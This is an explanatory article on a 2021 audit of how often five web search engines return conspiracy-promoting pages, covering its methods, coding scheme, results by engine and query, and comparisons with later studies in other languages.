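# Aleksandra Urman's audit of conspiracy theories in web search results

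## How the audit measured conspiracy theories in search results

In 2021 Aleksandra Urman, Mykola Makhortykh, Roberto Ulloa and Juhi Kulshrestha measured how often five web search engines return pages that argue for conspiracy theories. *Where the earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job* appeared in the journal *Telematics and Informatics* in July 2022. Urman worked in informatics at the University of Zurich, Makhortykh in communication and media studies at the University of Bern, Ulloa at GESIS, a German social science institute, and Kulshrestha in politics at the University of Konstanz. Urman had defended a dissertation on political polarisation on social media at the University of Bern in May 2020 and moved to Zurich that September, according to the University of Zurich's page *Dr. Aleksandra Urman*.

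Most earlier work on conspiracy theories online had looked at social media, where believers cluster and false stories spread quickly. Urman and colleagues knew of no systematic analysis of ordinary search results; the closest was a study of Google's autocomplete suggestions about COVID-19. They thought the gap mattered because surveys find that people trust search engines more than established news media, and earlier experiments had shown that search results can sway opinions, even on how to vote. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) point out in *Data Voids* that people usually come to a search engine with a question, while social media users mostly take in whatever their feed shows them.

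Urman and her co-authors took two senses of "conspiracy theory" from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. One is a theory that explains events by a secret plot, usually among powerful people. The other is a theory that someone is keeping an important secret from the public, so a claim about the shape of the earth can qualify. Neither sense requires the theory to be false, so the researchers in effect separated true allegations of secret plots from false ones themselves when they chose which theories to search for.

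The researchers used an algorithm audit, which tests a system from outside by feeding it chosen inputs and analysing what it returns. Search companies keep their ranking code secret, so outsiders have few other ways to study it. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found that 78 dealt with search. Of the 176, 67 covered Google, 16 Bing, 10 DuckDuckGo, 9 the Russian engine Yandex and 8 Yahoo. The conspiracy audit covered all five, which were then the largest search engines worldwide by share of desktop searches.

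### Queries and locations

The audit used six short queries. Three were names of conspiracy theories: "flat earth"; "new world order", a supposed scheme for a tyrannical world government; and "qanon", the belief that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of powerful child abusers. The other three were subjects that attract such theories: "9/11"; "illuminati", an eighteenth-century Bavarian secret society that supposedly still holds power in secret; and "george soros", the financier and philanthropist. Each author proposed queries, and together they chose three of each kind that they all agreed were well known in at least the United States and Britain. They relied on their own judgment because there was no established ranking of theories by worldwide popularity.

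The audit separated the names of conspiracy theories from broader subjects because people search for them with different intentions. Someone who searches for a theory by name is probably already interested in it, while someone who searches for "9/11" may only want to know what happened that day. If the search engine shows the second person a page claiming that the US government staged the attacks, they encounter the theory while looking for something else, which is called incidental exposure. Urman and her coauthors expected searches for the names of theories to return more conspiracy-promoting results than searches for the broader subjects.

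This is a sensible guess, but the audit did not observe any searchers. It looks doubtful for "qanon", which was widely covered in the news in early 2021, so many people presumably searched for it out of curiosity about a headline. Urman and colleagues themselves flagged "new world order", which is also an ordinary phrase for international politics after the Cold War.

The searches ran from rented Amazon servers in California, Ohio and London. California votes reliably Democratic, and Urman and her co-authors considered Ohio a swing state; Amazon had no suitable servers in a solidly Republican state. They included London to check whether the findings held outside the United States. They used only English queries in English-speaking places so that differences between locations would reflect the location itself and not a data void in some language. A data void is a search term for which little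 reliable material exists, so unreliable pages rank high. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018. Golebiewski and boyd cite the phrase "black on white crime", which hardly anyone outside white supremacist circles put on a website until the press wrote about it in 2015.

Data collection took place in two waves, on 18–19 March and 8–9 May 2021. Six queries, five search engines, three locations and two waves make 180 combinations, each with its own page of results.

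### The agents

The queries were entered by agents, programs that stood in for users. Each agent consisted of a desktop browser (Chrome or Firefox) with two plugins. One, called the bot, opened the search engine, entered the query and scrolled down the first page of results. The other, called the tracker, copied the page's code and sent it to a remote server. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) describes the routine in more detail. The bot clears the browser's cookies, cache and history, clicks through any cookie notice and waits for the start of the next minute before typing the query. It clears the browser again after each query. All the machines start a new routine together every seven minutes.

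These precautions are necessary because two people who enter the same query can see different results. Some of the difference is personalisation, the adjustment of results to the person searching. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) compared real users with fresh accounts in 2012–13 and attributed differences in 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results to personalisation. In their controlled tests, only a logged-in account and the location of the user's internet address had a measurable effect. The audit's agents had no accounts, and Urman and her colleagues varied the agents' locations on purpose.

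Search results also differ for reasons unrelated to the user. Engines constantly update their indexes, and different data centres can return different results. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021) explain in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* that engines also shuffle results on purpose to test which order works best. Starting the agents at the same moment removes the effect of time. Running several identical agents at once deals with the shuffling, because researchers can compare a link that one agent gets by chance with the other agents' results.

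An earlier search can also affect the results of a later one. Hannák and colleagues searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", and got results about the chain's shops in Hawaii. The effect lasted about ten minutes. From February 2021, the audit's bot switched search engines after every query, so at least fourteen minutes passed before an agent returned to the same engine.

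The audit ran 12 agents per engine in each location in March, 180 in all, but only 6 in May, or 90 in all, because of its budget. Most agents finished their routine, but Yandex identified many of the agents using it as bots and blocked them. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), a later audit with five identical bots per location, also lost some data to blocking and faulty connections.

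The agents saw what a new user with a clean desktop browser would see. Ulloa and colleagues concede that scripted behaviour is not necessarily authentic. Nobody outside the search companies knows whether actions such as hovering a mouse over a link affect later results. The data also don't cover what someone would see after months of reading about QAnon while logged in to Google.

### From links to codes

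From each recorded page, Urman and colleagues kept only the organic results, which are the links the engine ranks itself, and left out advertisements and information boxes. They stopped at the first page because few people go further. Golebiewski and boyd report that on Bing, users go to the next page for fewer than 3% of queries. The first page is less clearly defined on DuckDuckGo, which loads more links as the user scrolls instead of dividing them into pages. Hannák and colleagues therefore cut its list at ten, but Urman and colleagues mention no cut-off.

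This left 375 unique URLs. Two trained coders read or watched what was behind each one and gave it two codes. The code for stance has four values:

- *Promotes*: the page gives arguments in favour of a conspiracy theory.
- *Debunks*: the page gives arguments against one.
- *Mentions*: a theory comes up, but the page takes no clear side, either because it offers no arguments or because it gives both sides equal room.
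- *No mention*: no conspiracy theory comes up at all.

The audit classified sources into six types: reference websites such as Wikipedia; media of any political leaning; science, which covers paper repositories and pure science news; social media; conspiracy websites, which are devoted to promoting one or more conspiracy theories; and "other" for the rest.

The examples in the table come from the paper and illustrate these rules. Where Urman and colleagues give only an example's stance, its source type follows from their definitions.

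| Page | Stance | Source type |
|---|---|---|
| Website of the Flat Earth Society | Promotes | Conspiracy website |
| FAQ of the 9/11 Memorial & Museum | No mention | Other |
| BBC article on 9/11 theories (2011) | Debunks | Media |
| Magazine history of the Illuminati (2016) | Mentions | Media |
| Peer-reviewed article doubting the official account of 9/11 | Promotes | Science |
| Amazon pages selling books on conspiracy theories | Promotes | Other |

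The Flat Earth Society is easy to code, though the labels are slightly circular. A site gets the label "conspiracy website" because it promotes conspiracy theories, so its pages will nearly always get the label "promotes" as well. The BBC article is only a little harder. It sets out 9/11 theories one after another and answers them, but a program that counted keywords might well have classed it as promoting them, which is a good reason to use human coders.

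The museum's FAQ gives the official account of the attacks without mentioning the conspiracy theories, so it counts as "no mention" even though its account contradicts them. A low share of debunking pages for "9/11" would therefore not mean that accurate pages were scarce.

"Mentions" seems right for the Illuminati article, which reports that people have blamed the order for the assassination of John F. Kennedy without arguing the point. But the category also includes pages that give both sides equal room. A page that presented the shape of the earth as an open debate would be coded the same way as a sober work of history and would not raise the share of conspiracy-promoting results, so the coding is probably too lenient on such pages.

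The journal article urges scholars of international relations to question the official account of 9/11 and draws on the "9/11 truth movement", a loose group of people who believe in a cover-up. The coders judged the article by its argument rather than by where it was published. Urman and her co-authors refused to cite it, reasoning that every citation adds to a paper's standing.

Amazon's book pages fit the categories least well. They carry a blurb and a price, and it is debatable whether a blurb "gives arguments". Coding such a page as "promotes" is defensible because it advertises the theory, but the page then counts as much as the home page of a society with a large stock of flat-earth material.

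The coders also judged only a page's main content. They ignored comments under a video and the headline that a searcher sees before clicking. That headline can give a different impression from the page itself. Golebiewski and boyd describe an example from 2017, after a mass shooting at a Texas church. *Newsweek* ran a headline that attributed to far-right media the claim that anti-fascists were responsible, but search engines cut it off before the attribution, so anyone who skimmed the results saw only the accusation.

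Before discussing their differences, the coders agreed on the stance of 87.7% of the URLs and on the source type of 82.4%. That leaves 46 disagreements about stance and 66 about source, which they settled by consensus. These are raw percentages. Two people who coded at random would also agree some of the time, and researchers often correct for this with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

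The paper doesn't report agreement corrected for chance. If both coders had used the four stances equally often, chance alone would produce 25% agreement, and kappa would be (0.877 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.84. If 60% of the pages had one stance and the others had 15%, 15% and 10%, chance agreement would be about 41% and kappa about 0.79. Both distributions are invented, but they suggest that the coding of stance was reasonably reliable. Neither figure shows which stances the coders disagreed about. Confusing "mentions" with "promotes" would weaken the headline finding, but confusing "mentions" with "no mention" would not.

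### The share and what it leaves out

With every URL coded, the authors calculated a share for each combination of query, engine, location and wave:

share of a stance = results with that stance ÷ all results

If a page of ten links for "illuminati" had three that promoted a conspiracy theory, two that debunked one, one that mentioned one and four that did not bring any up, the shares would be 30%, 20%, 10% and 40%. With several agents per combination, a link that all twelve agents saw could count once or twelve times. Urman and colleagues do not say which method they used, but the choice affects the shares only when the agents see different pages.

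The share takes no account of rank. The invented page scores 30% whether its three promoting links are at the top or the bottom. Rank matters because people click the second result less than a third as often as the first, although they look at it almost as much, according to *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013). Kulshrestha, who co-wrote the audit, had already worked on a measure that accounts for rank. In *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017), Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues studied political leaning in Twitter's search results. They took the score of the top result, then the average score of the top two, the top three and so on down the list, and averaged those figures, so that high-ranking items count for more. If a promoting link scores 1 and any other link 0, the invented page scores 0.63 with the three links at the top and 0.06 with them at the bottom.

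The share also doesn't reflect how often people enter each query. If a hundred times as many people typed "9/11" as "illuminati" (again, an invented ratio), the two would still have about equal weight in any average over the six queries. The agents never clicked on a result, so the audit doesn't measure which links people open. A teacher preparing a lesson on bad arguments and a teenager who is half persuaded may both type "flat earth" and get the same ten links, but open different ones.

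## What the five search engines returned

Results varied more by search engine than by any other factor in the audit. Google returned no links to conspiracy websites and almost no conspiracy-promoting results. The only exception Urman and colleagues report is a small share for "new world order" in May, on the California and Ohio servers. Yandex had the largest shares of conspiracy-promoting results and links to conspiracy websites. It also had the most links to social media and returned no scientific sources. Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo fell in between.

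The Moscow Times reported that about 65% of Yandex's first-page results promoted conspiracy theories, compared with almost none of Google's and 25–40% of those from the other three engines. Its report covered the preprint (the version posted before peer review), and the text of the paper gives no overall percentages.

*Which search engine serves up the most conspiracy theories?*, an article for which the technology site Input interviewed two of the authors, gives combined figures for pages that promote a conspiracy theory and pages that only mention one. These pages made up more than three-quarters of Yandex's results, more than half of Yahoo's, slightly under half of Bing's and DuckDuckGo's, and about a quarter of Google's. Roughly another quarter of Google's results debunked a theory, which leaves about half that didn't mention one, the highest share of any engine. For most queries Google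 returned about as many debunking pages as the other engines did, so it differed mainly in how many of its results didn't mention a conspiracy theory.

### Differences between queries

The ranges below cover Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo across all locations and both waves. Yandex's figures were higher for most queries, and Google's were at or near zero for all six.

| Query | Conspiracy-promoting share on the three middle engines | Other results |
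|---|---|---|
| "flat earth" | 25–50% | Debunking pages common on every engine |
| "illuminati" | 25–50% | Few debunking pages, except on Google |
| "george soros" | Under 30% | Many pages with no mention of a theory, some debunking |
| "qanon" | Up to 25% | Mostly debunking; no page without a mention |
| "new world order" | Under 20% | Many pages with no mention, or a mention without a clear stance |
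| "9/11" | Lowest of the six on Bing and DuckDuckGo; up to nearly 50% on Yahoo | No debunking pages |

These ranges make the top of The Moscow Times's 25–40% look a little high. If all six queries count equally, the average would be at most 37.5% for Yahoo and about 33% for Bing and DuckDuckGo. The newspaper's figure could still be right if "flat earth" and "illuminati" returned more links than the other queries, but it is safer to treat it as approximate.

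The middle three engines show little of the difference that Urman and her co-authors expected between queries that name a theory and queries about a broader subject. "Flat earth", a name, and "illuminati", a subject, have the same range, and the other queries in the two groups overlap heavily. This matters for incidental exposure, because someone who looked up the Illuminati out of historical curiosity was about as likely to see a page promoting a conspiracy theory as someone who searched for the flat earth theory by name.

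"Illuminati" also did worse than "new world order", although only the second is the name of a theory. The researchers convincingly attribute the result for "new world order" to the phrase's ordinary meaning. Google's results, for example, included an article on international relations by Anne-Marie Slaughter in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Urman and colleagues warn of this ambiguity in the published paper's methods section, but in the preprint they raised it only after reporting the result, so it is best read as an explanation found afterwards rather than a prediction.

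To explain the results for "illuminati", Urman and her colleagues point to how widespread the theory is and how often popular culture refers to it, as in Dan Brown's novels. This seems incomplete, because fame should also produce film reviews, plot summaries and rebuttals. The flat earth theory is famous too, yet every engine returned pages that argue against it. A more likely reason is that fewer people bother to refute the Illuminati theory, so believers' pages face less competition. Google did return some rebuttals, though, so they were not entirely absent from the web.

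### Sources, locations and waves

Media and reference sites made up a large part of the results for every query except "flat earth", which had the highest share of conspiracy websites, followed by "illuminati" and "qanon". "Qanon" also had the highest share of media sites, probably because the movement was in the news at the time.

A page's stance depended heavily on its type of source. Every page from a conspiracy website promoted a conspiracy theory. Social media pages often did too, and "other" sites, such as Amazon's book pages, had the next highest share. Very few media or reference pages promoted a theory, and most either mentioned one without taking sides or didn't mention one at all. Scientific sites had the highest share of debunking, and media sites also supplied a good deal of it.

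This partly explains the ranking of the engines. Input reported that more than half of Yandex's links led to conspiracy websites. An engine that fills its first page with these sites and social media will return a high share of conspiracy-promoting results whatever the query. Google had the largest proportion of scientific sources and drew on types of site that rarely promote conspiracy theories.

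Location and wave made little difference. The one clear exception was that scientific sources were more common in London than in the two American locations, and more common in March than in May.

Later work partly supports the finding that the engine matters more than the location. Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+*, analysed 561,317 results collected in Britain, Germany and France in spring 2024. The choice of engine had the largest effect on how many low-credibility sites appeared, and location had a comparatively minor effect. Yandex and Mojeek, a small British engine, returned over eight times as many such sites as Google and Bing. Bing was therefore close to Google in that study, whereas in the 2021 audit it was about halfway between Google and Yandex. Bing may have improved since 2021, but the two studies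 measured different things. Rönnback and colleagues searched for LGBTIQ+ issues, rated whole websites instead of single pages, and left out platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, where the 2021 audit found much of its conspiracy-promoting material.

Location mattered more in *Googling the Big Lie* (de León, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024), a study by three members of the audit team and a new colleague. It used 360 agents in the same three locations to search for news about the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Among articles that dealt directly with the claim, Google favoured those that refuted it thoroughly. Bing and DuckDuckGo returned a large share of articles that supported the claim or failed to debunk it, though the share varied by location. The stability of the 2021 results may therefore not extend to theories that are still contested in the news.

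### Why Google's share was so low

The ten links an agent records don't show why a page is missing from the first page of results. The page may not exist, or the engine may not have added it to its index, the stored copy of the web that it searches. The engine may have indexed the page but ranked it low because few sites link to it or few users click on it. Or the company may have changed its ranking to push such pages down.

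von Nordheim, Bettels-Schwabbauer and colleagues (2023), in *The different worlds of Google*, discuss three influences of this kind: the supply of pages, the demand from users, and the company's incentive to invest in better results. They had differences between countries in mind, but the same influences could separate search engines. Supply is the easiest to rule out. All five engines can draw on the same public web, so a shortage of good pages about the flat earth cannot explain why Google and Yandex gave such different answers to the same query.

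User demand is a more plausible explanation. If people who distrust Google move to other engines and click on conspiracy pages there, their clicks may push those pages up the rankings. Carolina Are, who studies conspiracy theories at City, University of London, told Input that this kind of migration is happening. Yandex's results may also reflect its incentives. Its main market is Russia, so it probably has less reason to spend money cleaning up results for English queries.

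*Bing's Top Search Results Contain an Alarming Amount of Disinformation*, a 2019 comparison from Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute, helps with the question of the index. Researchers ran 13 queries on Bing and Google and rated up to 50 results for each by hand. Most queries were neutral, such as "fluoride" and "Rothschild family". For "George Soros", Bing returned seven far-right sites, one neo-Nazi site and one article from the Russian state outlet RT, while Google returned three far-right sites. Across 12 queries, Bing returned at least 125 sources of disinformation or misinformation and Google 13.

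The total seems to leave out the thirteenth query, the exact phrase "who was behind 9/11". Google returned 27 far-right, untrustworthy or RT pages for that phrase, and Bing returned 33. Adding them lowers the ratio from almost 10:1 to about 4:1.

When the researchers searched for "who planned 9/11" without quotation marks, Google returned no far-right or untrustworthy pages in its top 50, while Bing returned 14 far-right sites and two dubious YouTube videos. Google had evidently indexed plenty of dubious pages about the attacks but ranked them low unless the search was for an exact phrase. So in 2019, at least, the difference between the two engines came largely from ranking. Two weaknesses of the study are that all the searches came from a single university's internet address and that the Bing searches were tied to one Microsoft account, so earlier searches may have affected later ones.

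A search engine can rank pages low without having decided to suppress them. In the preprint, Urman and colleagues wrote that the absence of conspiratorial information on Google "is attributed to" the company's efforts to reduce misinformation. In the published paper, they changed this to "might be attributed to". The softer wording is better because the evidence is thin. They cite two sources. One is a 2020 article from the research group AlgorithmWatch, with a headline about slander and disinformation that search autocomplete still suggests. The other is Google's guidelines for quality raters, the people who judge samples of its results. The guidelines discuss conspiracy theories and include an example about 9/11. They are good evidence of what Google wants its results to look like, but they don't show that its efforts produced the results in the audit.

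The paper's conclusion was not revised in the same way. In both versions, Google "has managed to mitigate the problem", and Google's example shows that other engines could do the same. This causal claim assumes the explanation that the discussion section presents only as a possibility. Roberto Ulloa was more cautious after the team had met with Google, telling Input that the team was not sure whether the results were intentional or a by-product of Google's settings or the way it trained its algorithm.

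Deliberate effort is probably a large part of the explanation. FSI noted that Google had publicly promised to act against false information and said it planned to rank RT and the Russian state outlet Sputnik lower, but this evidence comes from outside the audit. A stronger test would repeat the same queries before and after a known ranking change. Researchers could also search for the exact titles of the missing pages to see whether an engine had indexed them.

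### Bing's shared index and the data void for "9/11"

Yahoo and DuckDuckGo get part of their results from Bing, which explains why the three engines returned similar results. Urman and her co-authors write that all engines except Google consistently returned conspiracy-promoting pages, but the other four are not all independent cases. De León and colleagues left Yahoo out of their later study because smaller engines often use the same underlying algorithm as larger ones, and Rönnback and colleagues chose only engines they considered independent.

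Yahoo's results for "9/11" differed from Bing's despite their shared index. Yahoo's conspiracy-promoting share came close to 50% in some combinations of location and wave, while on Bing "9/11" had the lowest share of the six queries. Yahoo also returned fewer media pages for it. Either Yahoo reordered what it got from Bing or it added pages from elsewhere, but the audit's data don't show which.

"9/11" was also the only query for which, according to the paper, no engine returned a debunking page. Urman and colleagues suggest a data void, in which some pages give the official account and others argue for a conspiracy, but the first kind does not answer the second. This is hard to reconcile with their coding rules, where the example of a debunking page is the BBC's 2011 article on 9/11 theories. The article may have come up for another query, such as "new world order", or been added only as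 an illustration (the preprint does not contain the example), but the paper does not say. Either way, the BBC had published a rebuttal ten years before the audit, so the material existed, but the engines did not rank it on the first page for "9/11". FSI made a similar point about Bing in 2019, arguing that there was plenty of good material about George Soros and that the problem was how Bing ranked bad sources.

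### Weak points in the numbers

The choice of queries matters most for the middle three engines. Their conspiracy-promoting shares were high mainly for "flat earth" and "illuminati". For the other four queries, all were below 30% except Yahoo's for "9/11". Six other well-known theories might have produced a higher or lower total. Google's result depends less on the choice, since it was at or near zero for every query, but six queries are still a small sample of what people type.

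Yandex's total is also incomplete, because Yandex blocked so many agents that the audit has no results from it for some queries. If those queries would have returned few conspiracy-promoting pages, the reported 65% is too high. In an extreme case, where half the queries were missing and Yandex would have returned no such pages for them, its share would fall to about 33%. That would still be far above Google's share but no longer clearly above those of the middle three engines.

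Urman and her co-authors acknowledge that little can be concluded about long-term stability from two waves only seven weeks apart. Google's one lapse appeared in May but not in March, and more waves might have found others.

The paper also reports only descriptive shares, without significance tests or margins of error. The number of agents can make the results look more precise than they are, because twelve identical agents that receive the same page provide little more evidence than one. On a page of ten links, each link accounts for ten percentage points. The gap between Google and Yandex is much too wide for this to matter, but the finding that Yahoo had "slightly lower" shares than Bing and DuckDuckGo could reflect a difference of a few links.

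### An earlier audit of conspiracy theories

Ballatore's *Google chemtrails* (2015) systematically analysed conspiracy theories in web search results before Urman and colleagues, who believed they were the first to do so. Ballatore developed a method for analysing how search engines represent a topic, applied it to 15 popular conspiracy theories on Google and Bing, and classified the results by type of content and ideological bias. The 2021 audit cites neither this study nor the Stanford comparison. It added three more engines, a comparison of locations and a second wave.

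According to von Nordheim and colleagues, Ballatore found that 48.4% of Google's results were conspiratorial, 14.1% neutral and 33.1% debunking. They also report that he linked differences between theories to the sources in the results, and that social media and blogs were especially likely to support a theory. The 2021 audit found much the same about social media.

The drop from 48.4% in 2015 to almost zero in 2021 doesn't show that Google solved the problem, because the two studies used different theories and search terms. There is also no reason to think that Ballatore's "conspiratorial" covers the same pages as "promotes" in the later audit. Chemtrails, the supposed poisons in aircraft trails that gave his paper its title, were not among the six queries used in 2021. Including more theories that only believers write about would raise the figure even if Google's ranking had never changed.

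Some real decline is still likely. The Stanford researchers found few bad sources on Google in 2019 for most of their queries, after several years of public criticism of the company. But their study used different queries and a different definition from the other two, so it can't serve as a midpoint between them. To measure the decline, researchers would have had to run the same queries each year and code the pages by the same rules.

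## How the language and wording of a query change the results

The 2021 audit used only English queries so that data voids in other languages wouldn't distort its comparison of locations. Its findings therefore can't show how Yandex treats conspiracy theories in Russian, the language of its main market, or whether Google does as well in Hungarian or Arabic as it did in English.

Most audits have a similar limit. In *Googling in Russian Abroad*, Toepfl, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) noted that nearly all earlier audits had searched from one country and in one language.

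The language of a query, its wording and the searcher's location can all change the results. Their effects are hard to separate because the three usually change together. Someone in Budapest normally searches in Hungarian, using phrases that Hungarians use. But a Russian speaker in Berlin may search in Russian, and two Germans may look up the same politician with very different words.

### Searches in other languages

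Toepfl and colleagues studied the effects of language and location separately. In November 2020 they sent Google four queries about COVID-19 in both English and Russian, through servers in Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Germany and the United States. The queries ranged from "COVID-19" to "COVID-19 conspiracy theories". They ran eleven rounds of searches and collected the top 20 links from each search, for a total of 8,800 results. Two coders read the 1,161 different pages that these results linked to.

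The share of results with an undebunked conspiracy theory was almost the same in both languages, at 6.9% in Russian and 6.6% in English, but the theories blamed different people. Of these conspiratorial results, 35.5% in Russian blamed plotters from the United States, compared with 5.8% in English. In the Russian searches, every page that blamed Americans had ties to Russia's ruling elites, for example through state ownership. Sites with such ties made up 33.1% of all Russian results and 3.8% of English ones. The 2021 audit's coding would have missed this difference because it recorded whether a page promoted a theory but not whom the theory blamed.

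Location mattered little except in Ukraine. Russian-language queries brought similar results in Russia, Belarus, Germany and the United States. In Ukraine, only 4.7% of the results were conspiratorial, compared with 8.6% in Russia, and none of them blamed Americans. Toepfl and colleagues think the most likely reason is that Ukraine had blocked Yandex, Russian social networks and many Russian news sites.

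Dabran-Zivan, Baram-Tsabari and colleagues (2023), in *Is COVID-19 a hoax?*, found a wider gap between Russian and English results. In spring 2022 they searched Google for the theories that 5G causes COVID-19, that the disease is a hoax and that it is a biological weapon. They searched in English, Russian, Arabic and Hebrew from ten countries and kept the first ten links, which gave 330 results. They rated 39% of the Russian results as at least moderately conspiratorial, compared with 18% of the English ones. Yet 70% of the Russian results rejected the theory, nearly as many as the 74% in English.

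Both Russian figures can be true because the 39% comes from an average of four criteria. Coders judged whether a page rejected the theory, contradicted accepted science, presented some group as an enemy, and suggested malicious intentions. A page could deny that the virus is a weapon and still do badly on the other three. At least eight of the 90 Russian results both rejected the theory and counted as at least moderately conspiratorial, since about 63 did the first and about 35 the second. The paper's abstract describes the 39% as results that "supported conspiracies", which is too strong.

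The sample of 90 Russian results also contains far fewer than 90 different pages, because 82% of the results appeared in more than one country. The same overlap explains why Dabran-Zivan and colleagues found no significant difference between countries that shared a language.

The widest range of languages comes from von Nordheim and colleagues, who collected 1,259 Google links on eleven conspiracy theories in 12 countries and ten languages. They searched in August and September 2021, a few months after the audit's second wave. The share of links that confirmed a theory ran from 5% in Australia and Switzerland to 26% in Romania and 30% in Serbia. Four of the eleven theories overlap with the audit's queries:

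- QAnon: no confirming links in any of the 12 countries.
- Illuminati: confirming links in only a few countries.
- Flat earth: confirming links in seven countries, with the highest share, 25%, in Ghana.
- 9/11 as an inside job: 44% in Hungary and 36% in the Czech Republic, but none in Brazil or Ghana.

Google's good result for QAnon held up in other languages, while its result for 9/11 did not. But the 9/11 comparison is loose because von Nordheim and colleagues searched for the theory and the 2021 audit searched only for the date.

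Ghana's result is harder to reconcile with the 2021 findings, because the searches there were in English. Google returned almost nothing that promoted a flat earth in California, Ohio or London, and apparently nothing in Australia. With only about nine links per theory in each country, Ghana's 25% amounts to two or three links, so it is only a hint that location can matter within one language.

*Algorithmically Curated Lies* (2024), by a team including Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and Urman, covered Yandex, which these three studies did not. In June 2022 the team's agents searched Google, Bing and Yandex for "ukraine biolabs" in English, German, Ukrainian and Russian, from Paris, Frankfurt and Zurich. The query refers to a false story, popular with the Kremlin, that the United States was funding laboratories in Ukraine to develop weapons or study COVID-19.

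In English, the differences between the engines were similar to those in 2021, with 19.9% of Google's results promoting the story, compared with 71.1% of Yandex's. In Russian, Google's share was 63.8%, slightly above Yandex's 57.2% and well above Bing's 47.8%. Google's large advantage in English disappeared in Russian, but the gap between Google and Yandex was less than one link on a page of ten, which is too small to call Google worse.

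This was a single query about a story that was still developing. On Yandex, the share of results promoting the conspiracy theory for the Ukrainian query fell from about 55% to between 0% and 12.5% in two days, so a single snapshot is weak evidence. Kuznetsova and colleagues also summarise a 2022 study by Makhortykh and others, which found that Yandex tended to favour pro-Kremlin sources while Google was more likely to return criticism of the Russian authorities. Google's Russian results may therefore be much better on some political subjects than on the biolabs story.

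Results in Russian also don't represent non-English results in general. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, had coders judge 2,183 pages that four search engines returned in January 2024 for queries about pro-Kremlin narratives. The share that supported the narrative was 36% in Russian and 20% in English, but 15% in Ukrainian, 10% in Polish and 8% in Hindi. English had the third-highest share of the nine languages. The pages were sampled evenly across narratives, so the percentages don't describe what a user of any one engine would see. Many of the narratives, such as the claim that sanctions mainly hurt Europe, are not conspiracy theories.

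It is tempting to line up all these percentages, but each team counted something different.

| Study | What the searches were about | What counts towards the share |
|---|---|---|
| Urman and colleagues | Six theories or related subjects | Page argues for a theory |
| Toepfl and colleagues | COVID-19 and its origin | Page contains a theory and does not debunk it |
| Dabran-Zivan and colleagues | Three COVID-19 theories | Page has a high enough average on four criteria |
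| von Nordheim and colleagues | Eleven theories | Page confirms the theory |
| Kuznetsova and colleagues | The biolabs story | Page promotes the story |

Toepfl and colleagues used a much broader rule than the audit did. A news report that repeats a theory without comment would count as conspiratorial under their rule but as "mentions" in the 2021 audit. Their 6.6% for English therefore doesn't contradict Google's near-zero share in 2021. Comparisons between languages within one study are safer because the same rule applies to each language.

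### Why some languages do worse

The differences have two main explanations. Reliable pages about a theory may be scarce in a language, or they may exist but Google may do a worse job of ranking them than it does in English.

Dabran-Zivan and colleagues assume that scarcity is the main cause. Over 40% of their English results came from scientific journals, compared with none in the other three languages. This is good evidence that journal articles are scarce in those languages, since scientists publish mostly in English. But the researchers did not look for reliable Russian pages that Google had left off its first page, so they could not rule out poor ranking. A simple shortage also doesn't explain their Hebrew results well. Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Russian, yet 87% of the Hebrew results rejected the theory, the highest share of the four languages, though the sample had only 30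 results.

The Ukrainian exception in the study by Toepfl and colleagues is stronger evidence, and it suggests that ranking affected the results. Given the same queries in the same language as elsewhere, Google filled the page in Ukraine with no results that blamed Americans. Enough other material was therefore available, and Google could presumably have shown much of it to Russian speakers in Berlin too. Toepfl and colleagues add that Google promised to rank RT and Sputnik lower but made no equally rigorous commitment on Russia's domestic outlets.

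With 12 countries, von Nordheim and colleagues could only look for correlations. Countries with less press freedom had more confirming links (r = −0.64), which fits a shortage of good journalism. The correlation with national income, a rough guide to how much Google can earn from advertising in a country, was weaker and not statistically significant (r = −0.42). This slightly favours the shortage explanation, but press freedom and income are related, and the researchers say they can't separate their effects.

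Urman and her colleagues also noticed that Brazil and Ghana did better than their politics and incomes would suggest, with 7% and 12% of links confirming conspiracy theories. Both countries use a world language, which could explain the results in either of two ways. Searchers in Ghana can read rebuttals from Britain or Australia, which would relieve a local shortage, or Google may put more work into English and Portuguese because they serve richer markets.

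Kuznetsova and colleagues suggest a mechanism that combines the two explanations. All three engines favoured news outlets for the biolabs query. In English and German that often reduced the amount of misinformation, because large outlets had debunked the story. In Russian the same preference increased it, because the largest outlets are mostly pro-Kremlin. On this account, Google's results can be worse in Russian even if it doesn't neglect the language, because it applies a rule that works well only where the press is free. This seems the most convincing explanation for Russian, and it also fits the correlation with press freedom. It explains less about Ghana, where the searches were in English.

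### The words people choose

People who believe a theory often have their own vocabulary for it. Kleinen-von Königslöw, von Nordheim and Schütz (2025), in *Komplize oder Korrektiv?* ("Accomplice or corrective?"), used this vocabulary to test Google during the German election campaign of 2021. They first studied 143 posts from 36 channels on Telegram, a lightly moderated messaging service, and found a theory that Annalena Baerbock, the Green Party's candidate for chancellor, was a puppet of the World Economic Forum. According to the theory, the Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, wanted her to carry out a "Great Reset" that would ruin Germany.

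The researchers combined Baerbock's surname with four terms from the posts: "Schwab", "Great Reset" and the German words for "World Economic Forum" and "puppet". They repeated each combination with the misspelling "Bearbock", which people used on Telegram. They entered these eight queries on five dates between July and October 2021.

On average, 28.4% of Google's results supported the theory. This figure combines video results (44%), ordinary search results (33%) and news results (6%). Another tenth of the links contained other disinformation about Baerbock, according to Universität Hamburg. Of the 8,601 results coded (the 8,061 in the study's English abstract is evidently a mistake), only 1,068 came from Google. The rest came from YouTube, where the theory hardly appeared.

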